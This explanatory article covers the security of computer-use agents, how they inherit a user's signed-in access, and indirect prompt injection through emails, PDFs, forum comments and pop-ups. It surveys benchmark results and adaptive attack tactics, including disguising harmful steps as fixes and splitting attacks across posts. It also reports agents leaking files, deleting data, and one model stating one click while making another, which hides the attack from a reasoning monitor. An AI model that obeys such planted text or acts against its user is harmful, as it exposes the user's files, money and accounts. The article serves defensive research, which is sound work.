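# The security of computer-use agents, and why companies keep them off work devices

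## What is a computer-use agent, and what can it reach?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through the interface built for people. The model receives a picture of the screen, or a description of what is on it, and replies with an action such as a click or a line of typing. Other software performs the action and sends back the new screen, and this repeats until the model requests no further action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, now all offer computer-use agents that work on a customer's own computer.

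Computer-use agents are attractive because they can see the screen and click almost any visible control, which lets them use programs that have no interface for other software, such as an old accounting package or a company's internal dashboard. The drawback, according to Zhu and Cai (2026) in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, is that the effect of a click is harder to check beforehand than that of a structured request from one program to another. A structured request names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can check who is asking, reject a malformed request and keep a record. The effect of a click depends on the window layout, which field has the focus, timing and things the screen does not show.

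### The loop, followed through one errand

The model only produces text. A separate program, which Zhu and Cai call the harness, gives the model observations, carries out the actions the model requests, and holds the permissions. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they can damage.

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the printer's invoice that came by email this morning." The harness sends the model this request and a list of available actions. Anthropic's developer page *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, zooming into a region, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key and waiting. The model usually begins by requesting a screenshot, which the harness captures and returns. The model locates the mail program in the image and requests a left click at its pixel coordinates. The harness clicks there and takes another screenshot.

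With the inbox open, the model takes a few more rounds to open the message and the attached PDF, where it may zoom in to read a long account number. It then switches to the browser, opens the bank's page, types the payee and the amount into the form, and clicks the button. The next screenshot shows a confirmation or an error, and the model responds accordingly. The task ends when the model replies with text and no action. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the same cycle in five steps: send the task, inspect the actions the model returns, run them in order, send back the updated screen, and repeat.

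Anthropic advises customers of Cowork, its agent for office work, to keep computer use away from financial accounts altogether. Its help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says that the company trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, but that Claude may occasionally do so anyway.

Two details of the loop affect how well a person can supervise it. One reply from the model may contain several actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the harness runs one after another. Anthropic calls this a batch. Because a batch can complete a multi-step operation in a single turn, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm important steps to put the check before each action. The company also reports that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had worked without checking the result, and it recommends instructing Claude to take and evaluate a screenshot after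 every step.

The observation can also be an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. Operating systems and browsers maintain it mainly so that screen readers can describe those elements to blind users. Each entry has a role, such as "button" or "text box", and a label. OpenAI gives developers one set of tools that works from screenshots and coordinates, and another that returns the text of a web page with a list of its elements, so that the model can name the button to click. Many products combine the two approaches. According to MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex sees more inside Mac programs than agents that depend on screenshots alone, and uses coordinates when it has to.

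The action doesn't have to be a click, either. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, write short scripts that control the mouse and keyboard, because one script can combine many actions with loops and conditions. A definition of computer use limited to mouse actions would exclude agents that work this way.

### Desktop, browser, coding and personal agents

Products described as "agents" differ in what they read, which determines where an attacker can leave instructions for them, and in what they can do, which determines how much damage an attack can cause.

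| Kind | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop agent | Whatever the permitted programs show on the screen, including local files open in them | Click, type and drag in those programs, and sometimes run commands |
| Browser agent | Web pages, including pages behind a login | Follow links, fill in and submit forms, within the browser |
| Coding agent | Files in a code repository, the output of commands, documentation | Edit files, run commands and tests, propose changes |
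| Personal agent | Its owner's messages, calendar, files and accounts, and sometimes paired devices | Send, book, buy and edit, often on a schedule with nobody watching |

The desktop agent and the browser agent are both computer-use agents. The coding agent works mostly through text. Zhu and Cai stress that version control shows each of its changes as a diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new), that tests check some of the intended behaviour, though not all, and that a person can often undo a bad edit. They suggest that a narrow coding agent with these aids may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates an online account through screen pixels. They also note that a coding agent has a larger attack surface if it installs packages or uses the network.

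Products already blur the boundaries between these types of agent. Claude in Cowork first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then a browser, and finally the screen. Codex and GitHub Copilot began as coding agents but can now control the desktop, where they lose some of the coding agent's advantage. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to the feature in the Codex app, notes that changes made through desktop programs may not appear in the review pane until they are saved to disk and tracked by the project. It therefore helps to check which surface an agent was using in any measurement, because the product's name no longer tells you.

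### Access that comes with the session

A desktop agent normally doesn't need its own account or password. It works inside the session of the person who started it and can reach whatever that session can.

An agent operating a user's browser can use the websites where that user is signed in. When the user signs in, the site leaves a token in the browser and treats every request that carries the token as coming from the user, including requests the agent makes. In the invoice errand, the agent didn't need the bank password because the user was already signed in, though a bank that asks for a new code at each payment would have interrupted the errand. If a password manager fills in login forms, the agent can also get into sites where the user is signed out. In any permitted program, the agent can open whatever files the user can. On a work laptop connected to the company network, the browser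 can also load internal sites that outsiders can't reach, such as the staff directory, the wiki or the payroll system.

The records then show only the user as the actor, which is wrong or at least incomplete. OpenAI tells users to review website actions as if they were taking them personally, since sites may treat clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. The bank treats the payment to the printer as the customer's. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* likewise makes the user responsible for everything Claude does on the user's behalf, including purchases and sent messages.

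These agents do have some limits. On a Mac, the user must grant Codex the Screen Recording permission so that it can see the screen, and the Accessibility permission so that it can click and type. The user must then approve each program. OpenAI also bars the agent from operating terminal programs, authenticating as an administrator and approving the system's security prompts. Anthropic also asks for approval for each program, and blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default.

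Approving whole programs gives the user only coarse control, though. A browser counts as one program, but it may give access to the user's email, bank account and employer's systems. Programs can also open one another. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email app that opens in Chrome even though the user never let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing that window, but it can't stop the link from opening. Once a program is approved, most of what happens inside it goes unchecked. Anthropic says Claude clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

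Anthropic instructs developers to run computer use in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and its reference version runs a whole virtual desktop inside a container. The consumer version has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications, according to Anthropic's help page. A sandboxed agent can't reach the user's real files and open accounts, which are what make the consumer version useful.

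Moving an agent to a computer in the cloud does not by itself limit what it can reach through the user's accounts. OpenAI's Dots, a line of personal agents, run on virtual machines separate from the user's device unless the user connects it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, they can still connect to more than 4,000 apps and sign in to websites with saved passwords. The system withholds the passwords from the model, but the agent can use the accounts they open. Anthropic says of its own cloud sessions that isolation limits where the code runs, not what Claude can read or do through the access the user has granted.

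### From a developer beta to desktop products

Anthropic released the first version of its computer-use feature to developers in October 2024. The advance was narrow: the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, and so could indicate where to click. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably, as the programmer Simon Willison explained on his weblog. Anthropic labelled the feature a beta and warned that it made mistakes in reading screens.

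When OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications, was published, the best agent scored below 12.2%, while people scored 72.4%. Zhu and Cai recount that OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent later reached 38.1%, which OpenAI itself judged too unreliable for automating an operating system. These figures are historical, but they explain why the early products stayed in the browser. OpenAI's Operator ran in a remote browser on the company's servers, and by July 2025 OpenAI had folded it into ChatGPT's agent mode, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Anthropic Unleashes Claude as Your Digital Co-Worker*. That autumn, OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

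Computer-use agents moved onto people's own machines in 2026. Anthropic launched Cowork in January. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* describes how the open-source personal agent OpenClaw drew enough attention that Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others rushed out products meant to be more acceptable to businesses. On 23 March, Anthropic gave Claude control of the Mac desktop. A companion feature, Dispatch, let users assign tasks from a phone to their computer at home.

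The same announcement, Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), warns that computer use is still early compared with Claude's coding, that Claude can make mistakes, and that threats keep evolving. It recommends starting with trusted apps and not using the feature with sensitive data. Small (2026), in *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer*, reported security experts' concern that attackers could hijack such agents to reach personal data. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* judged that full desktop control brings a significantly larger attack surface than browser control. This was a journalist's reasoning, not a measurement, but the inherited access described above makes it plausible.

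Competitors followed within weeks. On 16 April, OpenAI let Codex operate Mac programs (MacRumors, *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac*, 2026). Users can also allow Codex to keep working after the Mac locks. Codex then unlocks the Mac for the length of a task, covers the displays, and locks it again if anyone touches the keyboard. In September, Meta's personal agent Muse drew millions of downloads, and OpenAI responded with Dots on 29 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that Dots need the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. Two days later, GitHub (2026) added desktop control to Copilot as a public preview for macOS and Windows.

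Google made the most recent of these releases on 19 November 2026, when Gemini gained the ability to control Mac programs (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app*). Gemini works in a background window while the user does something else, and the user chooses which apps it may use and approves key actions. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* adds that Gemini temporarily backs up every file it handles and deletes the backup when a new task begins or after 24 hours. The feature is available only to paying adult subscribers in the United States, and only in English.

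By mid-November, Claude's desktop control had spread to Windows but was still in beta. Anthropic offers it on its individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) but not on the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy, so Anthropic itself separates private from company use before any employer sets a rule. Google launched its version for consumer accounts. GitHub, whose customers include many companies, lets an organisation switch the feature off for its members.

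### Indirect prompt injection and attack success rate

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads while it works for its user. The attacker only has to send an email, publish a web page or write a comment that the agent will come across, and needs no direct contact with the agent or access to the machine. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, and one message tells the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000 to a given account. The injection succeeds if the agent makes the transfer. In the invoice errand, the same text could be in the PDF. Anthropic says an injection can cause harm only if the agent can both read material from sources the user doesn't trust and take actions that could hurt the user. An agent that reads incoming mail and operates a bank account meets both conditions.

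Researchers report how often such attacks work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The number depends heavily on what one counts. The rate per attempt, p, divides the successful attempts by all attempts. The rate within k attempts asks a different question: in what share of the test scenarios does at least one of k tries succeed? If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

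1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and a hundred give about 63%. It is easy to send many emails, so a success rate that looks negligible per attempt may not provide much protection. For ordinary work, Zhu and Cai note that an agent that completes a task with probability p completes it k times in a row with probability p^k, again only if its errors are independent.

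Real attempts are often not independent. The same hidden text shown to the same model tends to fail every time or to work quite often, so repeated tries add less than the formula predicts. Suppose the attack never works in half of a test's scenarios and succeeds with probability 2% per attempt in the other half. The average per attempt is still 1%, but within a hundred attempts the attacker succeeds in about 43% of scenarios, compared with the formula's 63%. An adaptive attacker, who revises the text after seeing how the agent responded, raises the figure because later attempts have better odds than the first. A success rate that testers measured over k attempts is therefore more useful than one calculated from p, provided they also state what they counted as an attempt and whether the attacker could learn between tries.

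## How can content on a screen take control of the agent?

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker relies on the access the agent already has and only needs to change what the agent does with it.

### A hijack from start to finish

Suppose an office manager asks her agent to read the suppliers' messages about next week's deliveries and enter the dates in a spreadsheet. An attacker emails a delivery notice to the firm's public address, with a PDF attached. The PDF gives a plausible date. In the same routine style, it also lists sending the firm's folder of contracts to an outside address as a step in confirming the delivery.

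The agent opens the PDF because the errand requires it. The harness takes a screenshot, which gives the model both the delivery date and the attacker's paragraph. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job, and its next reply requests a click on the contracts folder instead of the spreadsheet. The harness performs the click as it would any other. A few rounds later, the mail program sends the contracts from the manager's account, and the mail server records a message from a signed-in employee.

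The agent then goes back to the spreadsheet, enters the dates and reports that it has finished. The report is true as far as it goes, and the spreadsheet is correct. The manager will find out only if she was watching the screen or happens to look in her Sent folder. (Some tests, which a later section covers, count an attack only if the agent also conceals it from the user.)

The attack can fail at several points. The agent may never open the PDF, may skip the paragraph, or may recognise it as an attack. It may also try to send the folder but fail to operate the mail program. Researchers count success at different points, which accounts for much of the variation in their reported success rates.

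### Why the model can't reliably tell whose words it is reading

The harness receives the user's words separately from the screenshot, so it can label them for the model. Developers also train their models to put the user's request first. But the model produces its reply from everything it has received, and its tendency to prioritize the user's words comes from training; no other software enforces it. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

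In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to language models' inability to reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and reached a similar view, attributing every attack in them that worked through an agent's tools to misplaced trust in the source of an instruction. Chu sorted the papers alone, so it is somewhat uncertain that this holds for every such attack.

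Screenshots make it harder to separate trusted content from untrusted content. When a program hands an email to an agent as structured data, the sender, subject and body come in separate fields, and a developer can mark the body as untrusted. A screenshot has no such fields. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that it mixes the program's own interface with whatever strangers have written, so the Send button and an attacker's paragraph are both just pixels. A click is ambiguous for the same reason, since it may land on the program's toolbar or on a button the attacker controls.

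Trusted and untrusted content can appear right next to each other. Seip and colleagues treat a region of the screen as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. By that rule, the time shown beside a forum post is untrusted, because the post's author chose when to post, while the word "created" in front of it is trusted. The site's operator could tell them apart, but the model receives only an image of the screen.

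Telling the model to ignore every instruction on the screen would not help much, because many errands consist of following such instructions. To install a program, for example, an agent has to read the installation steps and carry them out. The model must therefore judge whether an instruction belongs to the user's errand, and an attacker can write one that seems to. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier Google model. It attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to ordinary emails, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so one more message looks like part of the work.

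Some attacks contain no instructions. If the printer's invoice in the earlier errand listed the attacker's account number, the agent could pay the attacker while doing what the user asked. Seip and colleagues built test cases of this kind, in which the false value has the same form as the true one. A filter that looks for commands would not detect these attacks.

### Where the attacker's words come in

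Visible text on a web page is the simplest channel for an attack. The attacker puts instructions for the agent in a forum comment, a review or a product listing. Earlier studies often assumed that the attacker controlled the whole page. Liao and colleagues let the attacker write only where a site accepts text from strangers, which is closer to what most attackers can do. People are already planting such text. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one per 78,000 addresses. The count doesn't measure how many agents read the injections or obeyed them.

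The user may be unable to see the malicious instructions. An agent that reads a page's code or its accessibility tree receives labels and descriptions that the browser never displays, and researchers have hidden instructions in labels meant for screen readers and in invisible form fields. An agent that works from screenshots alone would miss these, but it can read words inside a picture. An attacker can also change the model's response by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for such attacks, found that some detectors caught explicit written instructions and visible changes to images with moderate to high accuracy, but largely failed when the attack gave no explicit instruction or the change was imperceptible.

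An attacker can put a pop-up on someone else's page by buying an advertising slot or by exploiting a flaw in the site to insert a script. A clickable picture in an email serves much the same purpose.

Email, chat messages and shared documents arrive inside programs the user relies on, and they usually carry a sender's name. In tests by Liao and colleagues, attacks by chat message succeeded more often than attacks through a forum or a shared drive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never leaked a file in the forum or drive cases, but it did in 26.7% of the chat cases. Liao and colleagues suggest that an agent may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending a file is a natural thing to do in a chat program. Their data can't separate these two reasons.

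Web content can also cause harm outside the browser. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, describe a user who asks an agent to read a project's forum thread and install the project. A comment in the thread recommends first clearing a file that supposedly causes a conflict. The agent, which can use the terminal, deletes a file that matters, or weakens a permission, or uploads a stored password. An agent confined to the browser could read the same comment but could not run the command. (Malicious skills, the add-ons that users install into personal agents, are another way in and come up later with OpenClaw.)

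### From a click to a completed attack

Tests of these channels use different measures. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 such benchmarks and found that these differences limit comparison. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Kendall's W was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Some disagreement was expected because the four benchmarks covered different kinds of risk, but a good result on one doesn't show that a model would do well on the others.

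In the oldest of the well-known results, agents clicked on a planted pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps in which it appeared. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested the agents on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites. The testers placed each pop-up wherever the screen had room. It showed a short summary of the user's own request, an instruction to click at certain coordinates, and an "OK" label. The clicks did no damage, because the testers discarded them and let the task continue. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figure is out of date.

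The comparisons within the study are less dated than the average. Blank pop-ups drew clicks in fewer than 4% of steps, so the agents were responding to the words rather than the box itself. In the standard attack, the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess this from the screen, as someone buying an advertising slot normally would, the rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o on web tasks.

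Zhang and colleagues then tried warning the agent. A line in its standing instructions telling it to ignore pop-ups had no useful effect on GPT-4 Turbo. Repeating a more specific warning at every step worked much better, and the agent then clicked even a reworded pop-up in only 10.4% of steps. Yet it still clicked at least once in 44% of the tasks, because a long task gives the attack many chances. In another run, which involved searching for flights, the model wrote that it would click the departure field and then clicked the pop-up, so a monitor that read only the model's stated reasoning would have missed the attack.

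An agent can click on a pop-up or start on an attacker's task without completing the attack. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested browser agents built on leading models of the time, including reasoning models, by placing hand-written injections in copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers keep code. Its intermediate measure, as *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) defines it, is whether the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and its end-to-end measure is whether the agent completes that task. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often failed to complete the attacker's task, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security by incompetence". One such task was to create an access token for a GitLab project, which takes several correct steps on unfamiliar pages.

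Other researchers have not always distinguished between the two measures. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of attacks that reached their goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explicitly counts every diversion as a success. By that measure, unprotected agents were diverted by 36.1% to 61.1% of the attacks on Reddit and 14.6% to 29.2% of those on GitLab, depending on the model.

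WASP is also a fairly easy test. In one task, the user asks the agent to post a specific comment on a GitLab issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that the agent can do this without reading the issue description, which contains the attack. *ceLLMate* (2025) adds that WASP's fixed attacks seldom succeed from start to finish and no longer challenge newer models much. A low attack success rate on WASP today is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

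VPI-Bench tests attacks that could do more damage, since most of its cases involve the user's files or commands on the machine. Cao and colleagues built its 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email program. In just over half of them, the attacker wants both to leak private information and to change something without permission. The researchers used three language models to determine from the record of each run whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. The majority result matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

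Cao and colleagues tested two Claude models with full control of a computer and six models that worked only in a browser, through the open-source framework Browser-Use. The table shows four of these eight agents, with the percentage of attacks each agent attempted followed by the percentage it completed.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
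| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

The most quoted figures from this study, 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, are the highest values on any single platform. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-use system and that Browser-Use lacks. The first three columns fit that explanation, but on Messenger the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 16.7% of the attacks without those defences and 46.2% with them. The two groups of agents also faced different test cases, so the table can't show how much the defences contributed.

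The difference between platforms is easier to accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about two thirds of the attacks on BBC News, where the user only wanted a summary of the day's stories and the attack was a pop-up that looked out of place. On email, where the attack was just another message in the inbox, both Claude models recognised fewer than 16%.

### Checking the machine instead of the transcript

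Language models used as judges can misread a run, and an injection in the transcript may even mislead them. To avoid this, Liao and colleagues based their main result on scripts that inspect the machine afterwards to see whether a file is gone or a service has stopped. They connected OSWorld's virtual desktop to copies of a forum, a chat program and a shared drive, so that text on a website could lead to harm on the operating system. They combined nine ordinary tasks, 24 attacker's goals and four variations of wording to make 864 cases. The agent ran each case three times, starting on the page that contained the attack, and the attack counted as successful if it worked at least once.

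The attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-4o, 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. Operator's figure depends on an attentive user, because the testers counted an attack as blocked if Operator asked for confirmation before a critical action or warned that it had detected an injection, provided it did so at the right moment. When the testers gave Operator permission every time, as a distracted user might, the rate rose to 30.9%.

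Liao and colleagues also used a language model to judge how often the agents attempted the attacker's task, and found that they attempted it much more often than they completed it. GPT-4o made an attempt in 92.5% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to leak files through the forum in 53.3% of the cases designed for that but never succeeded, because finding a file, copying its contents and posting them takes many steps, whereas deleting a file takes one command. The WASP results showed the same pattern. It would be unwise to rely on agents failing at long attacks, since developers are working hard to make them better at long tasks.

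A more capable agent can be more vulnerable, because it is less likely to get lost before reaching the attack or to fail at the attacker's task. Liao and colleagues took the 50 cases that had worked best for the attacker and ran them from the beginning, so that each agent had to find its own way to the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for 25 of them. In 15 others it never reached the attack, and in 7 it began the attacker's task but failed to finish. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, rarely got lost, and the attack succeeded in 38 of the 46 cases with a recorded result, or 83%. Opus 4.6 never got lost, but it recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 cases, compared with 3 for Opus 4.5. It fell for the other 25, so better recognition brought the success rate back down to 50%, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

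These percentages describe the hardest cases. Xiong and colleagues later drew 50 forum cases at random from the same benchmark and ran the same fixed style of attack on the same model, Opus 4.6. The attack succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 50% for Liao and colleagues. The gap is probably mostly due to how the cases were selected. Xiong and colleagues also used only forum comments, which agents seem to trust less than chat, and required the agent to finish the user's task as well. A later section covers an audit of whether the older results still hold.

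### Attackers who learn from refusals

All the attacks in RedTeamCUA follow one template, a claim of importance followed by an emphatic demand. Newer models have become good at spotting that style, so Xiong and colleagues studied attacks that don't use it. Their method is "black-box", meaning the attacker can't look inside the model and works only from the agent's visible actions and the explanations it returns.

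Another language model, Grok 4.3, writes a forum comment for each case by combining a few general tactics, such as presenting the harmful step as a precondition of the user's task or matching the tone of the surrounding thread. If the attack fails, Grok reads the record of the run, works out why it failed, and adds a new tactic to a shared list. It gets up to ten attempts per case. Scripts check the machine's state, and an attack counts as successful only if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task in the same run.

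| Agent's model | Fixed text | Tailored text, up to 10 attempts | Tailored text plus lessons from failures, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash looks immune when tested on only the fixed text, but it does slightly worse than Opus 4.8 against an attacker who learns. Fifty cases are too few to reliably tell the two apart. The 24% for Opus 4.8 is 12 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%.

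The second column reflects both better text and more attempts than the first. Xiong and colleagues argue that extra attempts would not have helped the fixed text, because it would have been the same each time. This is only partly convincing, since a model doesn't always respond identically to the same screen. The second and third columns both allow ten attempts and differ only in the lessons, which added between 14 and 20 percentage points.

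In these runs the agents finished the user's task 94% to 98% of the time. The office manager likewise gets a correct spreadsheet, with no sign in it that anything else happened.

In one of the learned tactics, the attacker predicts an error that the agent is likely to meet during the honest task and plants a comment that presents the harmful action as the fix. The agent may distrust the comment at first, but when the predicted error appears, the comment looks well informed and the agent becomes more willing to follow it. Xiong and colleagues found this tactic while attacking Opus 4.6. Adding it unchanged to the basic list raised the success rate from 10% to 16% on Opus 4.8 and from 8% to 18% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

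Splitting an attack into parts also sometimes got past the newer defences. Xiong and colleagues tested an older method, StepJack, which spreads the attacker's goal over several linked forum posts that each look harmless. It succeeded in 10% of cases on Opus 4.6, 12% on Opus 4.8 and 14% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its success rate didn't fall on the models that had learned to reject the blunt template.

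A real attacker would seldom get as much feedback as Grok did. Grok saw the agent's screens and actions and learned after each run whether the attack had worked, while someone who posts a comment on a public forum may never find out that an agent read it. But a real attacker could practice on their own agent and then use the lessons elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues tested this with 50 new cases built around a task that was not used in the learning. The attacker wrote one comment for each case and could not revise it. With the learned tactics, the comment succeeded in 48% of cases on Opus 4.6, 20% on Opus 4.8 and 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without them, the rates were 28%, 12% and 6%.

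## Why are computer-use agents expected to be easier to attack than coding agents?

An attacker could put the same malicious comment on a forum page or in a code repository, as a bug report or a paragraph of documentation, but people usually expect an agent that works through a screen to be the easier target. Anthropic came close to arguing this when it opened its Chrome extension to more users. It wrote that all agents that process untrusted content face prompt injection, but that browsing increases the risk in two ways. Every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an attack, and the agent can take many kinds of action that an attacker could exploit, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

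Anthropic was comparing browsing with agents in general, and researchers give several reasons beyond its two. It helps to consider each reason separately, because each predicts a different experimental result and some may be true while others are false.

### More content from strangers, over longer tasks

An agent that books a hotel reads the hotel's description, guests' reviews, advertisements and perhaps a confirmation email, all written by people the user has never met. An agent that fixes a bug in a company's private repository may read only what colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls the places where a browser agent may encounter hostile instructions "effectively unbounded", since they include attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and arbitrary web pages.

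Computer-use agents may read more text than coding agents do that outsiders could have written. That would expose them to attacks more often without making them more likely to obey any given attack. Most benchmarks can't measure this difference in exposure because testers plant an attack in every run. To check the explanation, researchers would have to record ordinary use of both kinds of agent and count the passages per task that an outsider could have written. If the explanation is right, the count should be much higher for computer-use agents.

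Longer tasks also increase exposure, since each additional page is another chance for an attack to work. To test whether length matters only for this reason, researchers could vary the number of pages while keeping the share of hostile pages constant. If it does, the attack success rate per hostile page should stay flat. If the rate rises with length, longer tasks also make the agent more vulnerable to each attack, perhaps because it gives less weight to the user's request after many screens of other material.

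It is less clear that screen tasks are longer than coding tasks, since coding agents also take on jobs that last for hours. OpenAI trained a model to find injections against its browser agent, and some of the injections it found led the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. Those step counts are evidence of how long an attack can run, but they don't measure the length of the tasks users assign.

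### Reading pixels and checking clicks

Another explanation is that a screenshot, unlike structured data, has no label showing who wrote the text in it. A demonstration in NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* seems to fit this. The company's researchers opened an issue (a bug report) on GitHub containing a command that would download and run their code. Anthropic's demonstration version of computer use read the issue from a screenshot and ran the command. The coding agent Cursor, which received the issue as text, warned the user and refused. But the two products differ in many other ways, so the demonstration can't establish that the screenshot caused the different outcomes.

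A cleaner test would give one model the same injected paragraph twice, once inside a screenshot and once as text with its author labeled. If the missing label matters, the attack should succeed more often in the screenshot, and the gap should shrink when the testers remove the label from the text. The appearance of injected text can't replace a label. *MIRAGE* (2026), which planted text in screens from ordinary phone apps, found that how realistic a sample looked didn't predict whether the attack worked, so a filter that looks for visual oddities would be unreliable.

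Clicks cause a separate problem for software meant to stop a hijacked agent. An airline, for example, may have a rule against changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket. *NOMOS* (2026), a design for enforcing written policies, requires the agent to send a request that names the operation and the reservation. A gate then looks up the ticket's class and blocks the request if the rule forbids it. The gate accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so if an injection convinces the agent that the user has approved something, the gate still has no record of the approval.

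On the airline's website, the same change reaches the harness as a click at a pair of coordinates. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that the click can't be interpreted without the screenshot, so a rule about tool names and arguments isn't enough to judge it. A checker has to work out from the image which button is there and what it does. The screen may also change between the check and the click.

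Checkers still make many mistakes when judging desktop actions. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) had checkers sort 324 desktop actions into allowed, unrelated and unsafe, given the user's request and the state of the screen. The best checker got 79.9% right, and accuracy fell substantially on actions from runs where the researchers had added hazards to the environment. The users' requests were harmless, and nobody was trying to fool the checker.

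If this is why screen agents are easier to attack, it should make no difference in an experiment without any checks. To measure its effect, testers would need to enforce the same rule on both screen and coding agents, then count the forbidden actions that get through and the legitimate ones that the checker blocks. Without the second count, a checker that blocks every click would look perfectly secure.

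### More applications, and results that are harder to verify

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) notes that desktop work runs across browsers, office programs and files. Text in one program can therefore lead to an action in another. In an OpenAI example where the agent needed access only to a mailbox, a planted email told it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. If the agent had also had access to a file manager and a payment page, the same kind of attack could have caused more harm.

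One could test this by giving the same agent access to two programs and then ten, with the same planted text each time. The share of runs in which the agent starts on the attacker's task should hardly change, but the range of goals it can complete should grow.

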